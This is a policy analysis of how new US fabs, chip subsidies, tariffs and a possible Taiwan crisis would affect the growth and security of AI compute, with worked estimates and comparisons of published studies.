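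A new fab benefits from better chip designs as much as an old one does if it runs a similar process. A fab that opens a generation behind gets somewhat less computing power from each wafer, so its share of compute is lower than its share of wafers. This matters for Arizona, but if its fabs got a third less computing power from each wafer, for example, the 4.8 percent would only fall to 3.2 percent.

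AI's share of wafers cannot keep growing for long, because AI companies can outbid phone makers only until they have nearly all of the wafers. If AI used 30 percent of leading-edge wafers and that share grew by a factor of 1.67 each year, it would reach 100 percent in less than two and a half years. AI compute would then grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 each year instead of 3, unless chipmakers built fabs faster or designers improved chips faster.

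New fabs therefore matter more to AI in 2030 than the recent growth rate suggests. The growth in the formula also depends on fabs like this one. If wafer output grows by 20 percent a year, it rises from 100 to 207 in four years. A fab that makes 10 of those wafers provides only 4.8 percent of the total, but more than 9 percent of the 107 added. That growth would not happen if every government and company decided that one fab was too small to matter.

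A delay reduces the fab's share of output much more at the faster growth rate. If the fab takes five years to open instead of four, its opening share falls by two-thirds when output triples every year, but by only a sixth when wafer output grows by 20 percent a year. Measured in wafers, the American delay of eight to 18 months significantly reduces the fab's share but does not make the fab pointless.

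### What if advanced AI arrives before the fab?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He published this forecast on 13 November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He had previously expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

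Two weeks later, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate in which the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Part of the ten-year gap may come from definitions, because the forecasts are for different events. AI could match every expert in 2030 and still take years to replace people in factories, in hospitals and on building sites.

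A fab that opens at the start of 2030 matters much more if the decisive advance in AI comes in 2040 than if it comes in 2030. If the advance comes just as the fab opens, the fab contributes nothing to it, and AI companies would have to use chips from Taiwan and from fabs that opened earlier, such as TSMC's first two in Arizona. If the advance comes in 2040, the fab has ten years to supply chips for research and training, though its output would be lower for the first year or two.

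Opening the same fab in 2028 would add two years of production in either case. That raises the total from ten years to twelve in the 2040 case and from zero to two in the 2030 case, where the fab contributes only if it opens early. A government that takes Patel's forecast seriously should therefore care much more about converting existing lines, getting tools to unfinished fabs and ordering chips early than about building a new site. A four-year project that wins a grant in December 2026 would miss the 2030 date by almost a year.

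If a government gives each forecast date a 50 percent chance, the 2030 fab would have an expected five years of production before the advance, half as much as under the later date alone. Erdil is also uncertain, and gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI and surpasses every human expert, would happen before 2029. Even someone who shares Erdil's view should therefore allow for a substantial chance that a fab now being planned will open too late to affect an intelligence explosion.

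A fab that opens after advanced AI arrives could still be very valuable. Once an AI system can do an expert's work, each chip that runs it can generate more revenue, and companies would want as many chips as they could get. The fab would also still protect against a disruption in Taiwan if packaging and memory were available, which is doubtful before 2029 given the dates for the Arizona packaging plants and SK hynix's plant in Indiana. If advanced AI arrives early, a 2030 fab is therefore less likely to help a country develop it first, but the case for having chips to use it is stronger.

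Chip supply may also affect which forecast is right. If better algorithms are enough to produce advanced AI, it could arrive before any of the new sites opens. If researchers instead run short of compute for experiments, progress will take longer, and a fab that opens in 2030 would supply the chips they need.

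## Do chip subsidies and tariffs speed or slow the growth of AI compute?

A subsidised fab in Arizona increases the world's supply of AI chips only if its owner would not have built the same capacity elsewhere. Tariffs can act much sooner, because they raise the price of imported servers from the day they take effect. The American tariff on AI chips has had little effect on computing power so far, because it covers a narrow range of older chips and exempts large American data centres. In late 2026 the administration was working on a broader tariff.

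### Added and relocated capacity

To find what a subsidy adds, compare the world's output with and without it:

added output = output of the new fab − output its owner would have built elsewhere − output other fabs lose

A subsidised fab adds less to world output than it produces if its owner would have built it elsewhere anyway, or if it takes scanners or engineers that other fabs need. In an invented example, a subsidised American fab makes 20,000 wafers a month. If there was a 70 percent chance that its owner would otherwise have built the same fab in Taiwan, then on average 14,000 of those wafers would have been made anyway. If other fabs could have used its tools to make another 2,000, the subsidy adds an average of 4,000 wafers a month, a fifth of the fab's output.

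Relocation also delays production, because American fabs take eight to 18 months longer to build than Taiwanese ones. At 14,000 wafers a month, a 12-month delay means 168,000 fewer wafers. Making up that loss at 4,000 extra wafers a month takes 42 months, so a fab that opened at the start of 2030 would leave the world with fewer wafers in total until the middle of 2033.

Nobody can observe what a company would have built without a subsidy, so the 70 percent is a guess. For TSMC it may be too low, because a shortage of tools limits the company and a new site in Arizona does not give it more tools. The share is probably lower for memory makers and packaging contractors, which had less money of their own. Subsidies to Intel and Samsung may also add capacity that nobody would have built otherwise, but that capacity adds to AI compute only if the two companies win orders for AI chips.

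Totals of announced investment don't show whether subsidies and tariffs speed or slow the growth of AI compute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, counts $540 billion in chip and electronics investment announced since 2022, including 17 new fabs. ITIF's *Short-Circuited* (2025) credits the CHIPS Act with putting the United States on course to make nearly 30 percent of the world's leading-edge chips by the end of the decade, up from almost none. But the American share would rise to 30 percent even if all the new fabs replaced fabs in Asia and world output stayed the same.

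In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) study learning by doing, the fall in a fab's costs as it gains experience. They used text analysis to identify government support in many countries, then estimated an economic model of chip production. Their preliminary estimates suggest that learning by doing is weaker than commonly believed and that much of it crosses borders, probably because chip designers carry knowledge between the manufacturers they work with. If so, splitting production between Taiwan and Arizona loses little of the benefit of experience, and one country's subsidy also slightly lowers costs in other countries. They left simulations of how subsidies change total output to later work.

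### What higher American costs do to supply

*Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) puts production costs at TSMC's Arizona site 50 percent above those in Taiwan. The paper comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. Its figure falls between TechInsights' estimates of less than 10 percent and more than 100 percent.

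Even if wafers made in Arizona cost 50 percent more, the price of an AI chip would rise only slightly. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, so for every $100 of sales it spent about $25 on production, including memory and packaging. Assuming wafers account for $5 of that, making them in Arizona would add $2.50. Nvidia could absorb this and still have a margin above 70 percent.

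The higher cost of the fab matters more, because it limits how much a chipmaker can build. If an American fab costs $24 billion and a Taiwanese one $20 billion, a fixed budget buys a sixth less capacity in America. The 35 percent tax credit cuts the company's cost for the American fab to $15.6 billion if all the spending qualifies, so the same private budget builds 28 percent more capacity there than in Taiwan. Taxpayers provide the other $8.4 billion. The credit raises world output if a lack of money limits construction, as it did for memory makers in 2023, but does much less when toolmakers cannot deliver.

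### What the January 2026 tariff covers

President Donald Trump imposed the chip tariff on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), set the duty at 25 percent of a product's value, starting the next day.

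The duty applies to processors that fall into one of two bands, and to machines containing those processors. Each band sets limits on memory bandwidth and on total processing performance, which is how many trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on.

| | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
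| First band | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 |
| Second band | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 |

Nvidia's H200 falls into the first band. It can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls into the second band. Because the bands have upper limits, the duty doesn't apply to faster chips. Nvidia's B200 has a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second, well above both bands, and Rubin is faster still.

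Chips inside the bands are exempt if they are for American data centres, research and development, startups, repairs, consumer electronics, civil industry or the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses. The data-centre exemption applies only to sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. That is enough for roughly 78,000 H100s, excluding networking, storage and cooling, so smaller operators must qualify under another exemption. The government does not refund the duty on re-exported chips, which, as the trade group ECIA notes, gives it a share of the revenue from permitted sales to China.

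*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid almost none of the duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, and attributes this to the data-centre exemption. The duty covers only narrow bands of chips, which probably mattered more than the exemption. By then, most AI companies were buying newer chips outside those bands, which would have entered free of the duty anyway.

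### Broader duties under discussion

The proclamation describes a second phase, with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and a programme that lets companies offset some of the tariff cost if they invest in American chip production. The administration had not adopted this phase by early December 2026.

Plans for a broader tariff were well advanced, though. Officials were considering duties on products that contain chips, including data-centre servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, which cites a Politico report from 27 August. They had also indicated privately that January's exemptions might not carry over. The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to update the president on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, but nothing had been published by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor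 tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad tariff was coming and that companies committing to American manufacturing would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

The United States could impose separate tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows them in response to unfair foreign trade practices. On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China, support more manufacturing capacity than their markets justify. It proposed a tariff of up to 15 percent for Taiwan. None of these tariffs is in effect, and USTR has not reached a finding on Mexico, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The lack of a finding on Mexico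 matters for AI because factories there assemble many of the servers that American data centres buy.

| Measure | Rate | Would AI servers pay? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232, first phase | 25% | Rarely | In force since 15 January |
| Section 232, second phase | Not set | Probably, unless exempt | Under discussion |
| Section 301 capacity duty on Taiwan | Up to 15%, or 25% in an alternative plan | No, under the draft | Proposed, with hearings from 25 January 2027 |

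The draft for Taiwan exempts servers, processors, network switches and chips, as 羅 reports in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (2026). Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete server rack from Taiwan would enter free of the new duty, but a company that shipped the cooling and power parts separately and assembled the rack in Texas would pay the duty on those parts. That is a strange result for a policy meant to bring manufacturing to America, and companies can ask USTR to change it until 5 January. The proposal for South Korea also exempts semiconductors, because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안's *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (2026).

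An earlier 10 percent Section 301 duty has applied to certain Taiwanese goods since 24 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). Analysts in Taiwan expected it to have little effect on the chip industry, TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) reports. Tariffs on metals probably cost data-centre builders more. In 2025 the administration put 50 percent duties on steel, aluminium and many copper products, which are used in server racks, power equipment and building shells, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

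### How the Taiwan deal rewards building in America

The trade deal the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026 ties relief from Section 232 duties to how much chip capacity a company builds in America. According to the Commerce Department's fact sheet, a Taiwanese company can import up to 2.5 times its planned American capacity duty-free while it is building, and pays a reduced rate on anything above that. Once the plant is complete, the duty-free quota drops to 1.5 times its capacity.

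A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month duty-free. When the fab opens, the quota falls to 30,000, but the fab's own 20,000 keeps the company's duty-free supply to American customers at 50,000. The formula thus rewards the company for replacing imports with American production. To sell more duty-free, it has to promise another fab.

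The tariff relief starts when construction does, so a company doesn't have to pay duties during the years it takes to build its fab. But the first phase of tariffs covers so few chips that TSMC gains almost nothing from its quota today, and the deal works mainly through the threat of a second phase.

American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* estimates how much such relief would reduce the cost of a general chip tariff. It assumes that half of the chips from Taiwan enter duty-free and the rest pay 10 percent, and that about 85 percent of imports from Mexico and Canada enter duty-free under their trade agreement with the United States. Together with the caps in other trade deals, these exemptions lower the estimated cost from $31 billion to $10 billion. The assumption about Mexico is doubtful because January's proclamation applies the chip duty even to goods that qualify under a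 free trade agreement. If the second phase kept that rule, the relief would be smaller.

It is also unclear whether a chipmaker's duty-free quota would exempt servers containing its chips from tariffs. TSMC builds fabs in Arizona, but companies such as Foxconn and Quanta sell the servers. The reported plan for phase two would base each company's quota on the American production it promises, so a server maker without a fab might get nothing unless TSMC could pass on part of its quota. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) raises similar doubts about who would qualify for the offset programme, and argues that companies investing in AI data centres should qualify.

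### What the CCIA estimate depends on

A 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would put about $900 billion of American data-centre investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an October update of its June study. CCIA first calculates how much the tariff would add to the cost of a data centre:

effective tax = equipment share of spending × imported share × tariff rate = 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6%

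The 78 percent comes from a market survey of data-centre spending in 2024. The 80 percent is the midpoint of the World Trade Organization's range of 70 to 90 percent. CCIA then estimates how much of the planned investment each kind of builder would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond the period studied.

| Builder | Share of investment | Portion affected | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
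| Large cloud companies using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers and AI cloud companies relying on debt | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **20%** |

In June CCIA applied the 20 percent to $2.25 trillion of planned spending and got $450 billion. If it used the same percentage to get $900 billion in October, it assumed planned spending of $4.5 trillion. A $900 billion loss over five years is $180 billion a year, or about 0.56 percent of American GDP, and CCIA says it would threaten 474,000 jobs.

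The effective tax is reasonable for a tariff without exemptions. It ranges from 13.7 to 17.6 percent, depending on the imported share. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* includes a 2025 estimate that a 100 percent chip tariff would raise the cost of an AI server by up to 75 percent. If the effect scales with the tariff rate, a 25 percent tariff would raise it by up to about 19 percent, or roughly 15 percent of the cost of a whole data centre.

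Tariff relief could change the result more than any other assumption in the first step. If half of all imports were duty-free and the rest were taxed at 10 percent, as American Action Forum assumes for Taiwan's chips, the average rate would be 5 percent and the effective tax 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 3.1 percent. CCIA's estimate assumes no relief, but Lutnick has promised exemptions to companies that commit to American manufacturing.

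The model's weakest part is its assumption about how builders react. CCIA chose the 10, 40 and 20 percent by judgement, and more than half of the total comes from companies that rely on debt. Halving the 40 percent assumed for those companies would reduce the investment at risk from $900 billion to $630 billion. CCIA defends the 40 percent by arguing that a 15.6 percent rise in costs uses up roughly all of the 11 to 19 percent return these projects usually expect on the owners' money. But this compares a one-time cost increase with an annual return.

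For example, suppose the owners of a $100 million data centre borrow $70 million at 8 percent and put in $30 million themselves. The data centre earns $10.1 million a year after running costs. The owners pay $5.6 million of that in interest and keep $4.5 million, a 15 percent return. If the tariff adds $15.6 million to the cost and the owners cover all of it with their own money, their return falls to 9.9 percent (4.5 ÷ 45.6). Some owners would then cancel. Others could raise their prices, especially while compute is scarce.

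CCIA also assumes that buyers would pay nearly all of the tariff because they have few other suppliers. Yet the same October update argues against tariffs because the supply of computing equipment cannot keep up with demand, and sellers that cannot increase output may have to pay part of a tariff themselves. A cancelled project would also free its chips for another buyer, so the cancellation would not necessarily slow the growth of the world's compute. Investment that moves to Canada or the Gulf would still add to that growth.

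The October update adds trade data showing that the number of processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to three and a half times its 2019 level. CCIA concludes that servers have become more expensive and that a tariff would raise prices further. But the figures do not show that computing power has become more expensive, because a server bought in 2025 can do far more than one bought in 2019.

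ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* calculates that a 25 percent tariff on all chips would reduce GDP per person by $170 in the first year, or roughly $58 billion nationally, and by a cumulative $4,825 by the tenth. ITIF would rather attract fabs with tax credits, which don't raise prices for chip buyers. The model does not estimate the effect on AI compute, and the tariff it assumes covers many more chips than the one now in force.

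### Would a tariff bring factories?

The administration argues that cheap imports explain why America lacks chip factories. According to the proclamation, the country uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs, which leaves its armed forces and industry exposed if imports stop. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer blames foreign governments that have subsidised their manufacturers for decades. In this view, a tariff removes the advantage Asian producers get from their governments, and companies respond by moving production to America. White House spokesman Kush Desai said in August that bringing chip factories back was a top priority for the president.

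A duty on finished chips would give companies a very strong incentive to make wafers in America if doing so exempted the chips. On a chip worth $100, the duty is $25, while making its wafers in Arizona adds $2.50 under the assumptions above. But a die made in America and packaged in Taiwan comes back as part of an imported chip. Unless the rules give credit for the American wafer, the company pays both the $2.50 and the $25. The Taiwan deal gives this credit through its quotas, so it is better suited to attracting fabs than a plain tariff.

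Companies including TSMC promised more American factories while they faced the threat of tariffs. The threat may not have changed their plans much, because a company that already wanted more American capacity could announce it in exchange for tariff relief.

Whether companies keep such promises depends partly on how long they expect the tariff to last. A fab needs many years to earn back its cost, and a president can change or end the tariff by proclamation in that time. The Supreme Court has already struck down other Trump administration tariffs, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Econbrowser's *Enhancing Affordability, Trump Style* (2026). A grant or tax credit for a finished fab is harder to take back than a tariff is to end.

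A tariff threat that never takes effect is the cheapest version of the policy for AI, since it may attract factories without raising server prices. But the threat works only while companies believe it, and they may stop believing it if the administration keeps postponing the second phase.

### Two cases of a 25 percent duty

A broad tariff's effect on compute depends mostly on whether producers can change their output. Suppose the world makes 1,000 AI server racks a year at $4 million each. American buyers have a fixed budget of $2.8 billion and buy 700, while buyers elsewhere have $1.2 billion and buy the other 300. The United States, which imports all its racks, then puts a 25 percent duty on them.

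If supply is flexible, producers make as many racks as customers order at $4 million each. American buyers pay $5 million each, so their budget buys 560, a fifth fewer than before. Other buyers are unaffected, and world output falls to 860.

With fixed supply, producers still make 1,000 racks and have to find buyers for all of them. If they kept charging $4 million, 140 would go unsold, so they lower the price until world demand equals 1,000 again. With p as the price they receive, in millions of dollars:

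2,800 ÷ 1.25p + 1,200 ÷ p = 1,000, so p = 3.44

| | Before the duty | Duty with flexible supply | Duty with fixed supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller receives per rack | $4.00 million | $4.00 million | $3.44 million |
| American buyer pays | $4.00 million | $5.00 million | $4.30 million |
| Racks going to the United States | 700 | 560 | 651 |
| Racks going elsewhere | 300 | 300 | 349 |
| **World total** | **1,000** | **860** | **1,000** |

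If the supply of racks is fixed, buyers in the United States lose 7 percent of their racks and buyers elsewhere gain 16 percent. Sellers bear about two-thirds of the duty through lower prices, which at least those at the top of the supply chain can afford. If Nvidia's price for a chip fell from $100 to $86 and its costs stayed at $25, its margin would still be 71 percent. Some of the extra racks abroad would probably go to American companies, which already have large data centres in other countries.

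The chip industry in 2026 is much closer to the fixed case, because its fabs are full and new ones take years to build. A tariff might shift even fewer chips than the table shows, because sellers have been rationing chips among customers instead of charging the most that buyers would pay. If an American company would pay $5.5 million for a rack that costs $4 million, it will still buy the rack when a tariff raises the price to $5 million, and the duty will reduce its profits.

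Over several years, chipmakers can adjust how much they produce, and those that earn less per chip or expect to sell fewer in America will plan fewer fabs. A tariff that began in 2027 would therefore affect world output mainly from about 2030, when the fabs they had decided not to build would have opened. American data centres would get fewer chips from the first year, because some would go abroad instead.

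## How far would onshoring protect AI hardware from a Taiwan crisis or another shock?

If Taiwan stopped exporting chips today, AI companies could keep running the chips they have, but they would get very few new ones. TSMC's Arizona fab would keep making wafers, but many of its AI dies would pile up in Phoenix because the packaging lines they need are in Taiwan. Shocks differ in which production steps they stop, and onshoring protects supply only if it covers every step that a given shock stops.

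### What each shock would stop

| Shock | What stops | Onshored step that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Taiwan | Most AI logic and packaging, some memory parts and substrates | Logic and packaging together |
| War over Taiwan | The same, plus much shipping from South Korea and Japan | Logic, packaging, HBM and substrates |
| Earthquake or power failure in Taiwan | Some of the island's lines, usually for days or weeks | Logic and packaging, if the plants have spare capacity |
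| Conflict in Korea | About four-fifths of HBM | DRAM wafer production |
| Halt in Chinese minerals | Gallium, germanium and others | Refining, but no chip plant |
| Loss of ASML | New EUV scanners, and later spare parts | None |

In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would cut Taiwan off without damaging a fab. TSMC could not export chips or import the materials to make them, and Taiwan would run short of fuel. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, the closing chapter of its 2023 report *Silicon Triangle*, puts the island's reserves at about ten days of natural gas and forty days of coal. Gas supplies 30 to 40 percent of Taiwan's electricity, and TSMC uses about 8 percent of the island's electricity, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). If the government gave fabs priority for electricity, they could probably keep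 running after the gas ran out, but TSMC still could not export the chips.

A war would do more damage. Bloomberg Economics (2026) warns that strikes on military targets could hit nearby fabs, that cyberattacks could cut their power, and that engineers might not want to work under siege. Fighting would also disrupt ports in South Korea and Japan, so HBM could run short even if nobody attacked a memory fab. Micron's plants in Hiroshima and Singapore would help if a conflict stopped Korean production, but much less if a war closed sea lanes across East Asia.

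Taiwan also lies on a seismic fault line (Thornhill, 2026, *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom*). Earthquakes usually stop production only briefly. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said it had more than 70 percent of its tools working again within ten hours. A fab in Arizona would keep making wafers after a worse earthquake, but it could not replace Taiwan's lost output if it was already running at full capacity.

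A conflict in Korea would leave Taiwan's logic and packaging lines short of memory. South Korea makes about four-fifths of the wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so world output of AI chips could fall by up to the same share. SK hynix's Indiana plant would not help for long, because it will stack wafers made in South Korea.

If an accident or an export ban stopped ASML's shipments, chipmakers could keep using their existing scanners for as long as spare parts lasted. Output would not fall at first, but fabs under construction would have no EUV scanners, whether in Taiwan or Arizona.

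Moving a fab to America can increase its exposure to a mineral ban. As Akimitsu recounts, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and a year later it barred sales of both to American buyers. That ban applied to buyers in Arizona but not those in Taiwan. It did not stop TSMC's American fab. Most gallium goes into optical, radio and power components, so a longer or stricter ban could still delay the servers that need them.

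### A missing input is worse than a dearer one

Akimitsu's argument that a cutoff of gallium matters more than its price rests on a standard result from economics. If a producer keeps using the same amount of an input, then:

percentage rise in product cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

For gallium the share is close to zero, which leaves a cutoff as the only serious threat.

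TSMC could absorb a large rise in electricity prices, but a power cut would stop a fab. War with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in spring 2026, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 percent. Epoch AI calculated that TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, or under 3 percent of revenue. If power prices rose tenfold, electricity would cost TSMC about 30 percent of revenue, and its operating margin would fall from just over 50 percent to about 23 percent.

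The closure also blocked about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. By one estimate, chipmaking uses 24 percent of the world's helium, so the remaining supply was still nearly three times what chipmakers needed. They could also outbid most other users. Epoch AI therefore thought it unlikely in April that either shortage would interrupt AI chip production.

Inputs that make up a tiny share of a chip's cost are also cheap to stockpile. If gallium accounts for 0.1 percent of that cost, a year's reserve costs 0.1 percent as much as making a year's chips. A year's reserve of finished AI chips would cost as much as a year's production and would soon be out of date. The Hoover Institution proposes a 25 percent tax credit on chip inventories above 45 days for companies such as carmakers and arms manufacturers. The credit would do little for AI companies, which install every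 chip they can get instead of storing them.

Governments could also pay for gallium production outside China, which would protect more against a ban on mineral exports than another fab would. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production if refiners installed recovery equipment. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, so new producers would probably need a subsidy or a guaranteed price.

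### What published estimates assume about losing Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones, based on 2024 capacity. Its model assumes that industries cut production in line with their chip supply, so a blockade reduces output of smartphones and other advanced electronics by 60 percent. In the model's scenario of a war between the United States and China, further shortages of materials and packaging increase that loss to 75 percent outside China. Bloomberg considers both scenarios unlikely for now. It assumes each lasts a year so that they can be compared, but expects that a real blockade would end much sooner.

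Other estimates of the economic cost use different measures. The Institute for Economics and Peace published dollar figures on its site Vision of Humanity, and Rhodium Group estimated companies' lost revenue. A 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated the fall in national output, according to Finviz's account of a New York Times report.

| Estimate | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
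| Bloomberg Economics | World GDP down 5.3%, US down 3.2% | World GDP down 9.6% ($10.6 trillion), US down 6.6% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | $2.7 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Rhodium Group | Up to $1.6 trillion a year in company revenue | No figure |
| Semiconductor Industry Association study | US output down 11%, China's down 16% | No figure |

The two war estimates are close, but the blockade estimates differ widely. Bloomberg's 5.3 percent is about $5.9 trillion, more than twice the institute's figure. Bloomberg's estimate for the United States, however, is less than a third of the industry study's. Different assumptions about how long a blockade lasts and how much trade gets through could easily produce gaps this large.

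None of these studies estimates the loss of AI compute. Bloomberg's 62 percent is probably too low for AI chips, because it includes capacity at companies such as Samsung and Intel, which make few of them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, almost all AI chips come from a single company in Taiwan, TSMC. Since TSMC also does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, a total cutoff would probably reduce new AI compute outside China by 90 percent or more.

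Recovery would depend on whether the fabs survived. Bloomberg Economics thinks that idle but intact fabs could need months to resume exports. Estimates of recovery time vary widely for fabs destroyed in a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites one report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction from a discussion that microprocessor production would stay at the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years. Twenty months looks optimistic, since a new fab takes three to five years to build and ramp up. But Samsung and Intel could expand faster in buildings they already have.

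### How much output would survive

Because the scarcest input sets output, the share of AI chips that survives the loss of Taiwan depends on whichever of logic and packaging has less capacity elsewhere. If memory and substrates are sufficient:

surviving share = min(logic outside Taiwan, packaging outside Taiwan)

| Logic outside Taiwan | Packaging outside Taiwan | AI chip output that survives | Dies left without packaging |
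|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

If a country has replaced only 10 percent of packaging capacity onshore, replacing 30 percent of logic capacity instead of 20 protects no additional chips during the crisis, because the extra chips can't be packaged. A government that wants insurance should spend on whichever step it has replaced least, even if another step looks more impressive.

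The unpackaged dies would still be useful after a blockade. If American fabs kept working through a one-year blockade with no packaging available, they would build up enough dies for 20 percent of a year's AI chips. When the blockade ended, Taiwan's packaging lines would otherwise have little to package for about three months, the time new wafers spend in a fab. The stored dies could supply those lines for most of that time. If a war destroyed the packaging lines, the dies could not be used until new lines were ready.

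The logic and packaging plants that survive a shock also have to be able to make the same chip. TSMC makes Nvidia's Rubin on its 3 nanometre process, which will not reach volume production in Arizona until the second half of 2027, so losing Taiwan's fabs today would stop all Rubin production. Nvidia could order more of its older 4 nanometre chips from Arizona and have them packaged by Intel in New Mexico or Amkor in South Korea, but it would first have to adapt and test the packages.

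Memory would limit production only if much more logic and packaging moved. SK hynix supplies 60 to 70 percent of Rubin's HBM and buys the base dies from TSMC. If SK hynix lost all of those dies, Samsung and Micron would still supply 30 to 40 percent of the memory, or a little less because Micron also makes DRAM in Taiwan. That would be enough for the 20 percent case.

If only 10 or 20 percent of AI hardware production survived a shock, it would still be substantial by recent standards, because the industry has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 20 percent of current output equals the industry's total output 21 months earlier, and 10 percent equals its total output two and a half years earlier.

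This protection may come too late, however. When *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, traders on the play-money forecasting site Manifold put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The post suggested that the first figure might be a bit high. By these odds, nearly 60 percent of the risk before 2030 falls by the end of 2027, and Amkor doesn't plan to open its packaging plant in Arizona until after that.

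### How long could AI developers go on?

Most of the world's AI chips would keep working for some time after new supplies stopped. AI chips generally last several years, though their exact lifetime is disputed, and chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

The growth rate gives a rough estimate. If additions have grown 2.5-fold a year, chips older than a given number of years, a, make up 2.5⁻ᵃ of the stock. Assuming that every chip works for exactly L years and that no new ones arrive, the share still running after t years is:

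share still running = 1 − 2.5^−(L − t)

| Years without new chips | Still running, five-year life | Still running, three-year life | Compared with uninterrupted growth, five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 84% | 39% |
| 2 | 94% | 60% | 15% |
| 3 | 84% | 0% | 5% |

Chips fail at different ages, and during a shortage operators would keep old ones running and take parts from broken machines. Replacement power supplies and network equipment could also become scarce, since Taiwan makes many of them. Still, AI companies could probably serve roughly their present number of users for two or three years.

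Their growth would end much sooner. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had access to about 2.7 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, or 17 percent. If their compute kept growing fourfold a year after the world's stock stopped growing, they would need half of that stock within about nine months. Most of the additional compute would have to come from competitors or from companies with their own plans for it, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle then owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

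After that, larger training runs would have to take chips from research or customers, and progress would depend mainly on better algorithms.

The longer a crisis lasts, the more surviving factories matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, notes that chips typically last only a few years, while the capacity to make them can supply new ones for many. If 20 percent of current chip output survived, it would add about 18 percent of today's stock of computing power each year. If chips last five years, far less than that would wear out in the first two years, so the world's computing power would still grow, though much more slowly than the 150 percent a year implied by recent growth.

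The United States would enter a Taiwan crisis with far more compute than China. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The LessWrong post suggests that the United States might keep much of this lead because it would almost certainly stop selling chips to China, though its author is very unsure. Chinese fabs would probably suffer less from a war than Taiwan's, so China could narrow the gap if it expanded production faster than the United States.

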